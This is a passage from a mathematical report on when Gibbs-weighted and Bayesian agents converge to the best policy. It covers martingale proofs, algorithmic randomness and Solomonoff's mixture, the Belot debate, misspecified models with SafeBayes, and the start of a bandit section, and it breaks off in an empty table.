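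w(π_0)·exp(β_n·(U* − ε/2)).

(In an uncountable class, the set B_{ε/4} again takes the place of π_0.)

Step 2. Hoeffding's moment bound gives E[S_n] ≤ exp(β_n·(U* − ε) + β_n²/8n). With c = exp(β_n·(U* − 3ε/4)), Markov's inequality then gives

P(S_n ≥ c) ≤ exp(−β_n·(ε/4 − β_n/8n)).

Once β_n/n ≤ ε, the right-hand side is at most exp(−ε·β_n/8). Whenever S_n is below c and the bound of step 1 holds, the posterior weight of the poor policies is at most

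(1/w(π_0))·exp(−β_n·ε/4),

which tends to 0.

Step 3 uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum is the expected number of events that happen, and a number with a finite expectation is finite with probability one. The events may depend on one another, which is essential here because Û_n and Û_{n+1} share n outcomes.

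If β_n grows faster than ln n, then ε·β_n/8 eventually exceeds 2·ln n. The probabilities in step 2 are then below 1/n² and have a finite sum, so S_n reaches its threshold only finitely often. The posterior weight of the poor policies therefore tends to 0 almost surely. The same argument works for each of ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the union of these countably many exceptional sets still has probability zero, so V_n → U* almost surely.

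For β_n = √n and ε = 0.1, the probability that S_n ever reaches its threshold after the first million outcomes is at most 0.64. The probability that it does so after the first four million is at most 0.000005.

For β_n = C·ln n, the bound in step 2 is n^(−Cε/8), which has a finite sum over n only if C > 8/ε. Better thresholds lower the required C to about 1/ε, but for any fixed C, the sum of the bound still diverges when ε is small enough.

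### Slower schedules

Step 3 is weak because it counts nearly identical events separately. The schedule ln n rises only from 13 to 14 between n = 442,414 and n = 1,202,604, yet the sum includes a separate probability for each of those roughly 760,000 sample sizes. The next step replaces these probabilities with a single one.

Step 4. Suppose we know the first n + 1 outcomes but not their order, and we also know all the later outcomes. Each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have come last, so Û_n(π) is the average after leaving out one of them at random. Averaging over which one is left out gives every outcome equal weight, so the expected value of Û_n(π) is Û_{n+1}(π). The average scores are therefore a reverse martingale, meaning a martingale as we go from large samples to small ones.

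Now fix a number b and let T_n(b) be the sum of w(π)·exp(b·Û_n(π)) over the poor policies. Since the exponential function is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that the expected value of T_n(b), given the same information, is at least T_{n+1}(b). This makes T_n(b) a reverse submartingale, and Doob's maximal inequality gives

P(T_n(b) ≥ c for some n ≥ m) ≤ E[T_m(b)]/c.

To prove the inequality, we start at a large sample size M, go backwards towards m, and stop at the first n for which T_n(b) ≥ c. Whether we stop at n depends only on what we know at that point. Given what we know when we stop at n, the expected value of T_m(b) is at least T_n(b), and hence at least c. So E[T_m(b)] is at least c times the probability of stopping, and letting M grow without limit gives the inequality. The bound is the same as Markov's inequality gives for sample size m alone, but it also covers every later sample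 size.

Assume that β_n never decreases, and consider the stretch of sample sizes with k ≤ β_n < k + 1 for an integer k. Let m_k be the first of them. Scores are never negative, so S_n ≤ T_n(k + 1) throughout the stretch. Take the threshold exp(k·(U* − 3ε/4)). The maximal inequality and the moment bound at m_k show that S_n reaches this threshold somewhere in the stretch with probability at most

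exp((k + 1)·(U* − ε) + (k + 1)²/8m_k − k·(U* − 3ε/4)) ≤ exp(1 − kε/4 + (k + 1)²/8m_k).

Since k ≤ β_n at n = m_k and β_n/n → 0, the last term in the exponent is eventually smaller than kε/8. The probability is then at most e·exp(−kε/8). These bounds form a geometric series in k, so their sum is finite however long the stretches are.

By Borel–Cantelli, S_n stays below its threshold in all but finitely many stretches. If there are any poor policies, U* − 3ε/4 is positive, so the threshold is at most exp(β_n·(U* − 3ε/4)), the level used in step 2. The rest of the proof is unchanged. For β_n = ln n, the first million outcomes fall into only 14 stretches.

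The schedule doesn't have to be monotone, because the maximal inequality covers every sample size after m_k, including those at which β_n returns to the same range. The agent can also choose β_n from its data, provided β_n always lies between two fixed schedules that both satisfy the conditions.

### What breaks without each premise

The reverse martingale requires only that the order of the outcomes doesn't matter, but Steps 1 and 2 also require the outcomes to be independent. Suppose a faulty instrument records the first outcome every time. Each record has distribution P and their order doesn't matter, but they aren't independent. In the row of fair bits, about half the bets then have a perfect score at every sample size. The agent moves its weight to those bets, and its value on fresh outcomes tends to 0.5 instead of 0.6.

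Other assumptions can replace independence. McGoff and colleagues use ergodic data, for which long-run averages converge to expectations, and a compact parameter space. They first show that the posterior's normalizing constant almost surely decays at an exponential rate, and then that parameters with a worse rate lose their weight.

Step 2 also needs bounded utility. Suppose the policies are infinitely many independent lotteries, each of which pays more than x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and the prior weights are proportional to 1/(j·ln² j). Among the first J lotteries, the largest payout on the first outcome is of order J^(1/3). The exponential of any positive multiple of this payout grows much faster than the prior weights fall, so the updated weights sum to infinity after a single outcome and cannot be normalized into a posterior.

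The prior must be fixed in advance because step 2 treats w(π) as a constant when taking the expectation. If a designer looks at the first n bits and then splits the prior weight equally between a bet with a perfect record and the safe policy, V_n → 0.5 under every schedule that tends to infinity. Step 4 also requires the same prior at every sample size.

The condition β_n/n → 0 keeps the exponent in step 2 negative. For β_n = λn and small ε, the exponent becomes positive, and the row of fair bits shows that an agent can then actually fail.

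### The average and the drawn policy

V_n is an average, but the Gibbs agent follows a single drawn policy. If the agent draws a new policy each round, the drawn policy's value may fail to converge almost surely even though V_n does.

In the earlier example, two equally weighted policies have values 0.6 and 0.5. When β_n grows logarithmically, β_n times the random error in the scores tends to zero, so the posterior weight of the worse policy is close to exp(−0.1·β_n).

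| Schedule | Probability of a bad draw in round n | Number of bad draws | Shortfall of V_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5·ln n | about n^−0.5 | infinite | about 0.1·n^−0.5 |
| 10·ln n | about 1/n | infinite | about 0.1/n |
| 20·ln n | about n^−2 | finite | about 0.1·n^−2 |

The first two rows use the second Borel–Cantelli lemma: if independent events have probabilities that sum to infinity, then almost surely infinitely many of them happen. The lemma applies because fresh draws are independent given the data. With β_n = 5·ln n, the agent makes about 2,000 bad draws in the first million rounds, for a total loss of about 200 units, or 0.0002 per round.

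In an infinite class, the condition from step 3 is also enough for the drawn policy. If β_n grows faster than ln n, the bounds on the posterior weight of the poor policies have a finite sum. Then, almost surely, for every ε, the agent draws a policy outside B_ε only finitely many times.

The problem arises because the agent randomizes anew in each round. With two policies, it could instead draw a single number R between 0 and 1 at the start and follow the worse policy whenever that policy's posterior weight exceeds R. The probability of a bad choice in each round would not change, but the bad choices would end once the weight stayed below R. The forecaster doesn't need to randomize at all, because her expected earnings are linear in the share s. If she stakes the posterior average of s, the value of her bet is exactly V_n.

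### Convergence on individual random sequences

Every particular infinite sequence of tosses of a 0.6 coin has probability zero, so an almost sure theorem guarantees nothing about any one of them. We might hope that the agent succeeds on every sequence that looks random. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf gave a precise definition of what it means for a sequence to look random. A Martin-Löf test is a program that lists a set of finite strings for each number m. The source must have probability at most 2^−m of producing a sequence that begins with a string from the m-th set. A sequence fails the test if, for every m, it begins with a string from the m-th set. It is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test. There are only countably many programs, so the random sequences together have probability one.

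Leonid Levin found an equivalent definition that uses Solomonoff's mixture. Let M be a universal mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which are sources whose probabilities can be approximated from below by a program and may add up to less than 1. A sequence is random for P exactly when the ratio M(x_1:n)/P(x_1:n), which measures the evidence against P, stays bounded as n grows.

Solomonoff's theorem implies that M's predictions converge to those of any computable P with probability one. It was an open question for years whether they converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, and Li and Vitányi's textbook contained an erroneous proof that they do. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) showed in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that the predictions of some universal mixtures fail to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequences, even when the source is a fair coin.

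Their construction starts with a binary sequence α whose n-th digit is 0 if M assigns probability at most 2^−n to the earlier digits followed by 0, and 1 otherwise. In the second case, the 0 branch has probability greater than 2^−n, so if the earlier digits have probability at most 2^−(n−1) under M, less than 2^−n remains for the 1 branch. By induction, M never assigns the first n digits of α a probability above 2^−n, which is their probability under a fair coin, so α is random.

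Next, let ν be the fair-coin measure restricted to sequences that come before α in lexicographic order. Wherever α has a 0, any sequence that matches α up to that point but has a 1 there comes after α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty. A program can approximate ν from below because its estimates of α only rise towards α.

Finally, we mix ν and M with weights 8/9 and 1/9. The result is still universal, since every source keeps at least a ninth of its former weight. But wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the new mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. This happens at a quarter of all positions.

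A forecaster who uses this mixture will turn down a sure payment of 0.6 to bet on 0 at those positions, where the bet is worth only 0.5. Her choice is therefore worth 0.1 less than the sure payment at least a quarter of the time, forever. She wins these bets along α, but the mixture cannot keep gaining evidence against the fair coin. Randomness bounds the ratio of the mixture's probability to the coin's from above, and dominance bounds it from below, so good and bad predictions must roughly cancel.

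A better choice of universal mixture might still have avoided the problem. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) ruled this out by proving that every universal mixture M fails on some sequence α that is random for the fair coin. The easier of its two proofs modifies M to give zero probability to a 1 wherever α has a 0. This modified source is already part of M and has a fixed minimum weight in it. At those positions, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 therefore add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin, so they cannot both tend to 1/2. The harder proof shows that M's probability for the digit that actually occurs does not converge to 1/2 along α. If it did, one could compress α by more than any random sequence allows.

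The journal version, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), shows that the error exceeds a fixed size at a positive fraction of positions (in upper density), and that rescaling the mixture's probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't help. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's result and the easier of Lattimore and Hutter's two results to computable sources whose conditional probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, such as the forecaster's 0.6 coin.

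The failures occur only on very special sequences. Computing α, for instance, requires a solution to the halting problem. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal mixture converges on 2-random sequences, which pass even the randomness tests that can use such a solution. The set of 2-random sequences also has probability one.

Some predictors succeed on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik construct one by mixing only over sources whose probabilities add up to 1 or nearly 1, so the mixture is not universal. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes a predictor that uses the single computable source that best explains the data. This predictor's total squared error is finite along every random sequence, and the expected total is bounded, as it is for Solomonoff's predictor.

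For i.i.d. data, a narrower class of models is enough, namely the coins with computable biases. With this class, the earlier convergence proof relies on only one property of the data, that the fraction of heads tends to θ. The agent therefore succeeds on every sequence with that property, whether or not the sequence is random.

The Gibbs agent also succeeds on every Martin-Löf random sequence, under some computability conditions. Suppose that there are countably many possible outcomes, that P and β_n are computable, that β_n grows faster than ln n, and that one program can list the policies, compute their utilities and approximate their prior weights from below. If the thresholds are rational, a program can then list, for every n, the strings on which S_n is too large. By step 3, the probabilities that S_n is too large sum to at most some finite C. For each m, the set of sequences on which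 S_n is too large for at least C·2^m values of n therefore has probability at most 2^−m, so these sets form a Martin-Löf test. A random sequence passes this test, so S_n is too large for only finitely many n. The same reasoning applies to the score of π_0 in step 1.

This argument doesn't work for Solomonoff's predictions because each prediction is a ratio of two quantities that a program can only approximate from below. A program may therefore be unable to list the strings on which the prediction is wrong. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* gives the same explanation, that the exceptional set has probability zero but there may be no test that detects it.

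In *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024) show that a Bayesian agent with a computable prior has estimates of certain effectively described quantities that converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random sequences. The relevant notion of randomness depends on the kind of quantity. They also determine when a computable rate of convergence exists. They see this as a response to Hermann Weyl, who wrote in 1916 that we cannot interpret theorems about probability one without understanding the sets involved.

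### Belot's objection

In the results of Huttegger and colleagues, "random" means random according to the agent's own prior. The exceptional set in Doob's theorem likewise has probability zero under the prior. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that this is a defect of Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because it requires a kind of arrogance. A Bayesian must be certain that her opinions will converge to the truth, even though for any Bayesian there is a rich infinite family of sequences on which they would not converge.

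He adds that open-minded agents fail on typical sequences. An agent is open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever she has seen so far, some further data would bring its probability below 1/2 and other data would bring it above. For each N, let the Nth set contain the sequences on which her probability is below 1/2 at some time after N and above 1/2 at another time after N. Each sequence in this set belongs to it because of some finite beginning, and every finite beginning can be continued to a sequence in the set, so the set is open and dense. The sequences that belong to all of these sets form a set that topologists regard as large. On each of them, her probability crosses 1/2 infinitely often and so never converges to 0 or 1.

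As *Pride and Probability* (2024) stresses, "typical" is a topological notion here, not a probabilistic one. Kadane, Schervish and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the topological standard is self-defeating because it demands extreme prior opinions about, for example, limiting frequencies. Any finite run of coin tosses can continue with enough heads to bring the fraction of heads close to 1, and then with enough tails to bring it close to 0. Sequences whose fraction of heads swings like this forever are therefore topologically typical, although they have probability zero under every i.i.d. coin model. An agent who gave them probability one would be certain, before seeing any data, that the frequency never converges.

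Huttegger also defends the theorems in a reply. He argues that in the limit, the agent has seen all the observations, so it knows whether a hypothesis about them is true. Converging to the truth is then a minimal requirement for learning from experience, and being certain of converging is not immodest.

Elga's reply, *Bayesian Humility* (2016), accepts that humility is permissible and argues that what rules it out for Bayesians is countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many exclusive events add up to the probability of their union. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to "heads for ever" and 1/2 to "heads until some toss N, then tails for ever". If she also gives every particular N probability zero, no run of heads changes her opinion. If the coin does land heads for ever, she stays at 1/2 and never learns the truth, so she gives probability 1/2 to her own failure.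 Countable additivity forbids this prior. Gong et al., in *Deceptive Credences* (2020), object that the supposedly modest opinions Elga proposes can be deceptive, meaning that they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

Belot's objection has less force against the theorem about the Gibbs agent, because "probability one" there refers to the source P that generates the data, not to the agent's own prior. The prior only has to give the good policies positive weight. Anyone who relies on the theorem must still believe that the data are i.i.d., which no finite sample can prove. But if the frequencies in a sequence never converge, the forecaster's average scores never converge either, so the data do not determine a best policy.

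Step 3 depends on countable additivity, but most of the guarantee holds without it. For a coin and a finite class of policies, the maximal inequality between two sample sizes m and M involves only finitely many outcomes, so it needs only finite additivity. Once k is large enough, the probability that the poor policies reach the threshold at any point in the k-th stretch is at most e·exp(−kε/8). For ε = 0.1 and k = 1,000, this bound is about 1 in 100,000.

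## When every model is wrong

The Bayes agent's convergence depends on a prior that gives the true distribution P positive weight. If no model in the class equals P, the class is misspecified, and the agent can fail in two ways. The posterior may settle on the model that describes the data best, even though the best action comes from using a different model. In a rich class, the posterior may also never settle on the best description. A smaller learning rate can help the posterior settle, but it can't change which model describes the data best.

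### The closest model can recommend the wrong action

In a finite class, the law of large numbers determines where the posterior goes. The average log-likelihood of a model Q tends to

E ln Q(X) = E ln P(X) − KL(P, Q),

so if one model has the smallest relative entropy KL(P, Q), it eventually takes all the weight. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces the general result to a 1966 paper by Berk and to later work by Kleijn and van der Vaart. He adds that more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally can't cure misspecification.

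Suppose each outcome consists of two independent bits, Y and Z. Y is 1 with probability 0.6 and Z is 1 with probability 0.9. The agent bets on Y and earns 1 if it is right. It has two models, A and B, with equal prior weights.

| Distribution | Probability that Y = 1 | Probability that Z = 1 | Relative entropy from P | Best bet on Y | Value of that bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
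| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.6 |

Model A is wrong about Y, but B is much further off about Z, so each observation favours A by 0.287 nats on average. If we ignore random fluctuations, the odds on A are about 311 to 1 after 20 observations. The agent bets on Y = 1 only while B has more than half the weight, which almost surely happens only finitely often. After the last time, the agent keeps earning 0.4, less than it would by guessing at random.

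The Gibbs agent weights the two policies "bet on 1" and "bet on 0", and Z has no effect on their scores. With λ = 1, the log-odds in favour of "bet on 1" rise by 0.2 per observation on average. After 20 observations, the odds are about 55 to 1 and V_n ≈ 0.596. As n grows, V_n tends to 0.6.

Raising the likelihood to a power λ < 1 doesn't help the Bayes agent here. It multiplies the log-odds by λ, so with λ = 0.1 the agent needs 200 observations instead of 20 to reach odds of 311 to 1, still in favour of A. Syring and Martin note that the closest model typically gets the feature of interest wrong, and that the analyst can do nothing about this bias. They describe a Gibbs posterior as purposely misspecified, because it targets the feature directly without modelling P.

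The loss from misspecification does have a limit. For any model Q in the class, the mixture satisfies ξ(x_1:n) ≥ w(Q)·Q(x_1:n), and hence

KL_n ≤ n·KL(P, Q) + ln(1/w(Q)).

By the same steps as before (Pinsker's inequality and then Jensen's), the average expected shortfall over n rounds is at most

√(2·KL(P, Q) + 2·ln(1/w(Q))/n).

With Q = A, this tends to 0.40, twice the actual shortfall of 0.2. If the class contains a model very close to P, the average shortfall must therefore be small, whether or not the posterior settles.

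### Classifiers with lucky records

The posterior can also fail to concentrate on the closest model. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, prove this for an agent that predicts a binary label. The class is a countable list of classifiers c_0, c_1, c_2, ..., each of which outputs one binary feature as its prediction.

The best classifier, c_0, errs with probability μ on every example. The other classifiers are correct on "easy" examples and guess independently at random on "hard" ones. If a fraction 2μ′ of the examples are hard, each of these classifiers has an error rate of μ′, which is greater than μ.

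Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so the agent turns each classifier c into a family of models. In the model (c, θ), the classifier errs with probability θ on every example, regardless of the example's features. The prior on θ can be uniform, but the prior on the classifiers must fall slowly, roughly like 1/k for the k-th classifier. Rissanen's universal prior for the integers meets this condition.

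With μ = 0.2, μ′ = 0.3 and 1,000 examples, the good classifier makes about 200 errors. Its likelihood under the best-fitting θ is 2^(−1000·H(0.2)), or about 2^(−722), where H is the binary entropy. About 600 examples are hard, so the first of the other classifiers with a perfect record typically appears at an index near 2^600. Its prior weight is about 2^(−600), ignoring smaller terms in the exponent, and its likelihood with θ = 0 is 1. The posterior therefore favors it over the good classifier by about 120 bits, and this lead grows with the sample.

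This is a Bayesian version of the row of fair bits. A formula in Grünwald and Langford's earlier version of the paper shows that, for a fixed θ, the likelihood is a Gibbs weight on the number of correct predictions, with learning rate ln((1 − θ)/θ). The rate is 1.39 at θ = 0.2 and grows without limit as θ tends to 0. Fitting θ to the data therefore gives the highest learning rates to the luckiest classifiers.

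The theorem covers three methods that select a single classifier. Two pick the most probable classifier, one by using the best θ for each classifier and the other by averaging over θ. The third, minimum description length (MDL), picks the classifier that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the labels. The error rate of all three tends to μ′ whenever 2μ′ < H(μ). The largest possible excess is about 0.161, at μ = 0.2. For the full Bayesian mixture, the proven excess can come arbitrarily close to 0.0586 at the same μ, although Grünwald and Langford suspect that the true figure is as large as for the other methods. They also prove that the average error of the full mixture can't exceed H(μ) in the limit.

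The failure can occur even when the prior gives the model closest to the truth a large weight, as long as that weight is below 1. This model belongs to the classifier with the fewest errors, because the relative entropy of a classifier's best-fitting model is H(its error rate) minus a constant. The failure can even occur when the prior is right about which classifier is best, in the sense that nature picks the problem at random and makes each classifier the best one with exactly its prior probability.

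A steeper prior reduces the excess error. If the weights fall like 1/k², the earlier version's argument requires 4μ′ < H(μ), which no μ′ above μ satisfies when μ = 0.2. But if the best error rate μ is 0.05, the agent can still end up with an error rate μ′ of nearly 0.072.

Another algorithm succeeds with the same classifiers and the same prior. It minimizes a bound on the true error,

(error rate on the data) + √((ln(1/w(c)) + ln n)/(2n)).

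In the case with 1,000 examples, a good classifier with prior weight 1/2 gets 0.26, while the first classifier with a perfect record gets about 0.46 because its prior weight is tiny. Grünwald and Langford prove that this algorithm's error rate converges to the best achievable for every source. The Gibbs agent with growth slower than n also succeeds, since its earlier proof requires no assumption about where the labels come from.

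By this report's own calculation, a smaller learning rate on the likelihood also fixes the failure. Raising the likelihood to the power λ reduces the good classifier's penalty to 722·λ bits, while a perfect record still has a 600-bit penalty from the prior. The good classifier therefore has the smaller penalty once λ is below 0.83. Because good but imperfect records are more common than perfect ones, λ must be below about 0.81 for the posterior to settle on the good classifier.

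Enlarging the class is a less reliable remedy. Consistency theorems for misspecified models typically require the class to be either simple or convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its models. Grünwald and Langford point out that if we add all the mixtures, the closest distribution may no longer give the best classifications. The posterior would then settle, but possibly on a distribution that leads to poor decisions, as with Y and Z.

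### Regression with points that are too easy

The classification problem is artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; revised journal version 2017) looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Their agent predicts a number Y from up to 50 variables. The true regression function is 0.1·(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4), and the model with p variables uses the first p variables, with normally distributed noise of constant variance.

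The models are wrong about the noise. For each observation, a fair coin flip determines whether all the variables and Y are exactly zero or Y has noise of variance 1/20. The zeros lie on the true regression line, so they seem harmless. The closest model has the right four variables and coefficients, and its noise variance is the average, 1/40. It also has the lowest expected squared error in the class.

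Over the first 100 observations, the average squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times the optimum. The posterior moved towards models with too many variables and overstated the accuracy of its predictions. It recovered with much larger samples, but needed more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that it would never recover with infinitely many candidate variables. When they made the noise variance constant, ordinary Bayes performed excellently.

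They call their design "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data cause similar trouble. The effect was smaller but persisted when the easy points were only close to zero. Standard criteria for choosing a model (AIC, BIC and cross-validation) also had severe problems with these data.

A small example of theirs helps to explain the failure. The true coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the two models say 0.2 and 0.8. The expected log loss per toss, in nats, is

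- 0.778 for the closer model, 0.8
- 1.055 for the model 0.2
- 0.693 for an even mixture of the two, which predicts 0.5.

The mixture beats both of its components because its prediction of 0.5 belongs to neither. In the regression problem, a mixture of models with poor coefficients can likewise have a good log loss. For a single model with noise variance σ², the expected log loss is

(expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½·ln(2πσ²),

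so at a given variance, a low log loss implies a low squared error. This link does not hold for mixtures. A theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that the log loss of the Bayesian mixture will be nearly as good as that of the best model, even under misspecification, but its squared error can still be bad. The failure therefore requires a posterior that stays spread over very different models.

The same coin shows why a smaller learning rate helps. Each toss multiplies the odds of 0.2 against 0.8 by 1/4 for heads and 4 for tails. With learning rate λ, the expected factor per toss is

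0.6·4^(−λ) + 0.4·4^λ.

This is 1.75 at λ = 1 but below 1 for λ between 0 and 0.29. If the true probability were 0.8, the factor would be exactly 1 at λ = 1, as in the martingale argument. With only two models the agent still settles on 0.8, but with very many rivals, a factor above 1 means some could overtake 0.8 by luck. In general, the factor for any rival Q against the closest model Q* equals 1 at λ = 0 and has negative slope there, KL(P, Q*) − KL(P, Q). Each rival's expected factor is therefore below 1 over some range of small learning rates, provided the expectation is finite there. The width of this range depends on P, so the agent has to estimate a suitable rate.

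### Learning the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen found that choosing the learning rate that gives the data the highest probability under the mixture tends to pick rates close to 1 and doesn't improve the predictions. This method favors rates at which the mixture has low log loss, and that low loss conceals the problem.

Their SafeBayes method chooses a learning rate from a grid. For each rate, the agent goes through the data in order. Before each outcome, it computes the posterior from the earlier outcomes. It then records the expected log loss of a single model drawn at random from this posterior. The agent picks the rate with the lowest total. SafeBayes thus adds up the posterior averages of −ln Q(x_i), whereas ordinary Bayes adds up −ln of the posterior average of Q(x_i). This gives a high loss to a posterior spread over conflicting models. In the coin example, the even mixture has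 a loss of 0.693, but a model drawn at random from it has an expected loss of 0.916.

The main experiments used 25 learning rates from 1 down to 1/256. With the easy points, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data to reach a given squared error as when the model was correct. This is roughly expected, since half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment but better in a related experiment with a poorly matched prior.

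An earlier theorem by Grünwald supports the method. It assumes that the ratio of any two models' densities is bounded and that the prior puts enough weight near the closest model. Then the posterior at the chosen learning rate, averaged over all sample sizes so far, almost surely concentrates on models that are nearly as close. Bounded ratios are a strong condition, which normal distributions with unrestricted parameters violate. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the averaging is needed only for the proof.

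Jewson's 2026 review treats learning rates below 1 mainly as protection against overconfidence. Under misspecification, a smooth parametric posterior concentrates around the closest parameter but has the wrong spread, so a 95% interval may not contain that parameter 95% of the time. A smaller rate widens the posterior, but a single rate can't in general correct the spread for every parameter at once. Jewson lists several competing ways to set the rate, including SafeBayes, and describes the field as new and fast-moving.

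He also explains that a single outlier or a small change in a model's tails can move the closest model a long way, because log loss tends to infinity as the probability a model gives to the observed outcome tends to zero. No learning rate changes this, but other losses, such as those based on the β-divergence, are less sensitive to outliers. These losses can have a different minimizer when the model is wrong.

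### Weighting models or weighting policies

Policy weighting earns 0.6 on Y and model weighting earns only 0.4, but model weighting can do better when the task changes. Suppose that after 20 observations the agent must bet on Z instead. Model A assigns probability 0.9 to Z being 1, so the Bayes agent bets correctly at once and earns 0.9. The Gibbs agent can't use its weights on the old policies to bet on Z. If it has kept the raw data, it can score new policies on them, but it first needs the new utility function and a new set of policies.

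The Bayes agent has this advantage because its models describe the whole outcome. Martin and Syring regard having to model the whole outcome as a burden for an analyst who wants to know one quantity, but it also means that the agent can use its posterior to answer questions nobody had in mind when the data came in.

A model can also learn from data that carry no reward. Suppose the forecaster's coin comes from a mint whose coins all have the same heads probability, either 0.6 or 0.3, and she watches ten tosses of another coin from that mint, six of which are heads. She earns nothing on those tosses, but if she starts with equal weights on the two values, her probability that her own coin's value is 0.6 rises to 0.87. The Gibbs agent's policies for betting on her own coin all get the same score on these tosses, so its weights don't change.

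The Gibbs agent also needs its utility function before it can learn. It can't distinguish between two worlds that differ only in ways that don't affect that utility, which is efficient but becomes a problem if the difference later matters. Its designer must choose a learning rate as well.

A compromise is to keep the models but weight each by the score of the action it recommends. In the example, with λ = 1, the odds would favour B by about 55 to 1 after 20 observations, and the agent would earn close to 0.6 on Y. However, B is wrong about Z. With only A and B to choose from, no single set of weights works well for both bits, because choosing well on Y requires most of the weight on B, while a good probability for Z requires most of it on A.

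### What a universal class changes

Y and Z cause trouble because the class offers only two combinations of probabilities. A universal class contains every computable distribution, including the true one with 0.6 and 0.9. If that model's program is 30 bits longer than A's, it starts 20.8 nats behind, gains 0.081 nats per observation, and overtakes A after about 256 observations. The agent then switches to the right bet. The classification and regression sources are also computable if their parameters are, so a universal class over complete outcomes contains them and realizable convergence applies.

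If P is incomputable, every model is wrong again, but the average expected shortfall still tends to 0 when there are finitely many possible outcomes. This is because a computable distribution Q can be as close to P in relative entropy as we like, and by the bound above, the limit of the average expected shortfall is at most √(2·KL(P, Q)) for every such Q. This argument gives no general rate of convergence, because a closer approximation may need a much longer program.

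With infinitely many possible outcomes, even this argument can fail. Suppose each outcome is the first k digits of a fixed patternless infinite binary sequence, with probability proportional to 1/k². Any computable distribution gives the first k digits a probability of at most a constant times 2^−k. The expected log loss of every computable model is therefore at least a constant times the sum of k·(1/k²), which is infinite, while the entropy of P is finite. The relative entropy from P to every computable model is then infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing, though this doesn't prove that the Bayes agent fails here. The Gibbs agent's guarantee still covers this source unchanged, because that agent never assigns a probability to an outcome.

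No program can run the full universal mixture either, so any agent that can be built has to use a smaller class of models. That class may leave out P even when P is computable, and the agent can then fail in the same ways as the agent with models A and B.

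## When the agent sees only the results of its own choices

Every guarantee so far relies on full information. A gambler choosing among several slot machines sees only the payout of the arm he pulls. Each arm's payouts are still independent draws from a fixed distribution over values between 0 and 1, but the gambler's choices now determine which data he gets.

This problem is called the stochastic multi-armed bandit. A policy is the choice of an arm, its value is the arm's mean payout, and U* is the highest mean. Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the total expected shortfall over the first T rounds. If V_t → U* almost surely, the regret per round tends to zero. If regret is linear (grows in proportion to T), the agent loses a fixed amount per round on average.

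### Incomplete learning

Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, and the gambler knows this. Arm B pays either 1 or 0. Its chance of paying 1 is 0.6 with prior probability 0.45, and 0.4 otherwise, so its expected payout is

0.45·0.6 + 0.55·0.4 = 0.49.

A myopic Bayes agent, which maximizes expected utility on the next round only, pulls A. The payout of 0.5 carries no information about B, so the agent's posterior equals its prior and it pulls A again. If B is the better arm, the agent loses 0.1 per round forever, even though its prior gave the true model a weight of 0.45. Under full information, any positive weight would have been enough. The earlier proof fails here because both models assign the same probabilities to everything the agent sees.

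Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how well the product will sell at each. He showed that even a seller who plans optimally and discounts future profits may never learn the demand.

### Planning with a fixed discount

An agent that plans ahead may try B despite its lower expected payout, because if B is good, the agent can collect its higher payout for many rounds. Let a payout t rounds from now count γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Trying B loses at least 0.1 if B is bad and gains at most 0.1/(1 − γ) if B is good. So once the odds that B is good fall below 1 − γ, the expected loss from another pull exceeds the expected gain. A long enough run of bad luck brings the odds below this level. The agent then switches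 to A and never switches back, because A provides no information about B.

In this example we can compute exactly when the agent gives up. Consider a stint on B that lasts until failures exceed successes by one more than at its start. Let g be the expected value of γ^τ if B is good, where τ is the length of the stint (with γ^τ = 0 if it never ends), and let h be the same quantity if B is bad. The first pull either fails, which ends the stint, or succeeds, in which case two more such stints must follow. Therefore

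g = γ·(0.4 + 0.6·g²) and h = γ·(0.6 + 0.4·h²),

and the smaller roots satisfy g = 2h/3. The stint gains 0.1·(1 − g)/(1 − γ) on average if B is good and loses 0.1·(1 − h)/(1 − γ) if B is bad. It is worth starting if the odds that B is good exceed (1 − h)/(1 − g).

Each completed stint multiplies the odds by 2/3, so if one stint isn't worthwhile, no later one is. A stint on a good B ends with probability 2/3, by the standard gambler's ruin formula, and otherwise the agent stays with B forever. If it gives up after k stints, it therefore abandons a good B with probability (2/3)^k. The average shortfalls in the table weight each round by its discount, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

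| Discount factor γ | Lead of failures at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good B | Average shortfall if B is good | Average shortfall if B is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
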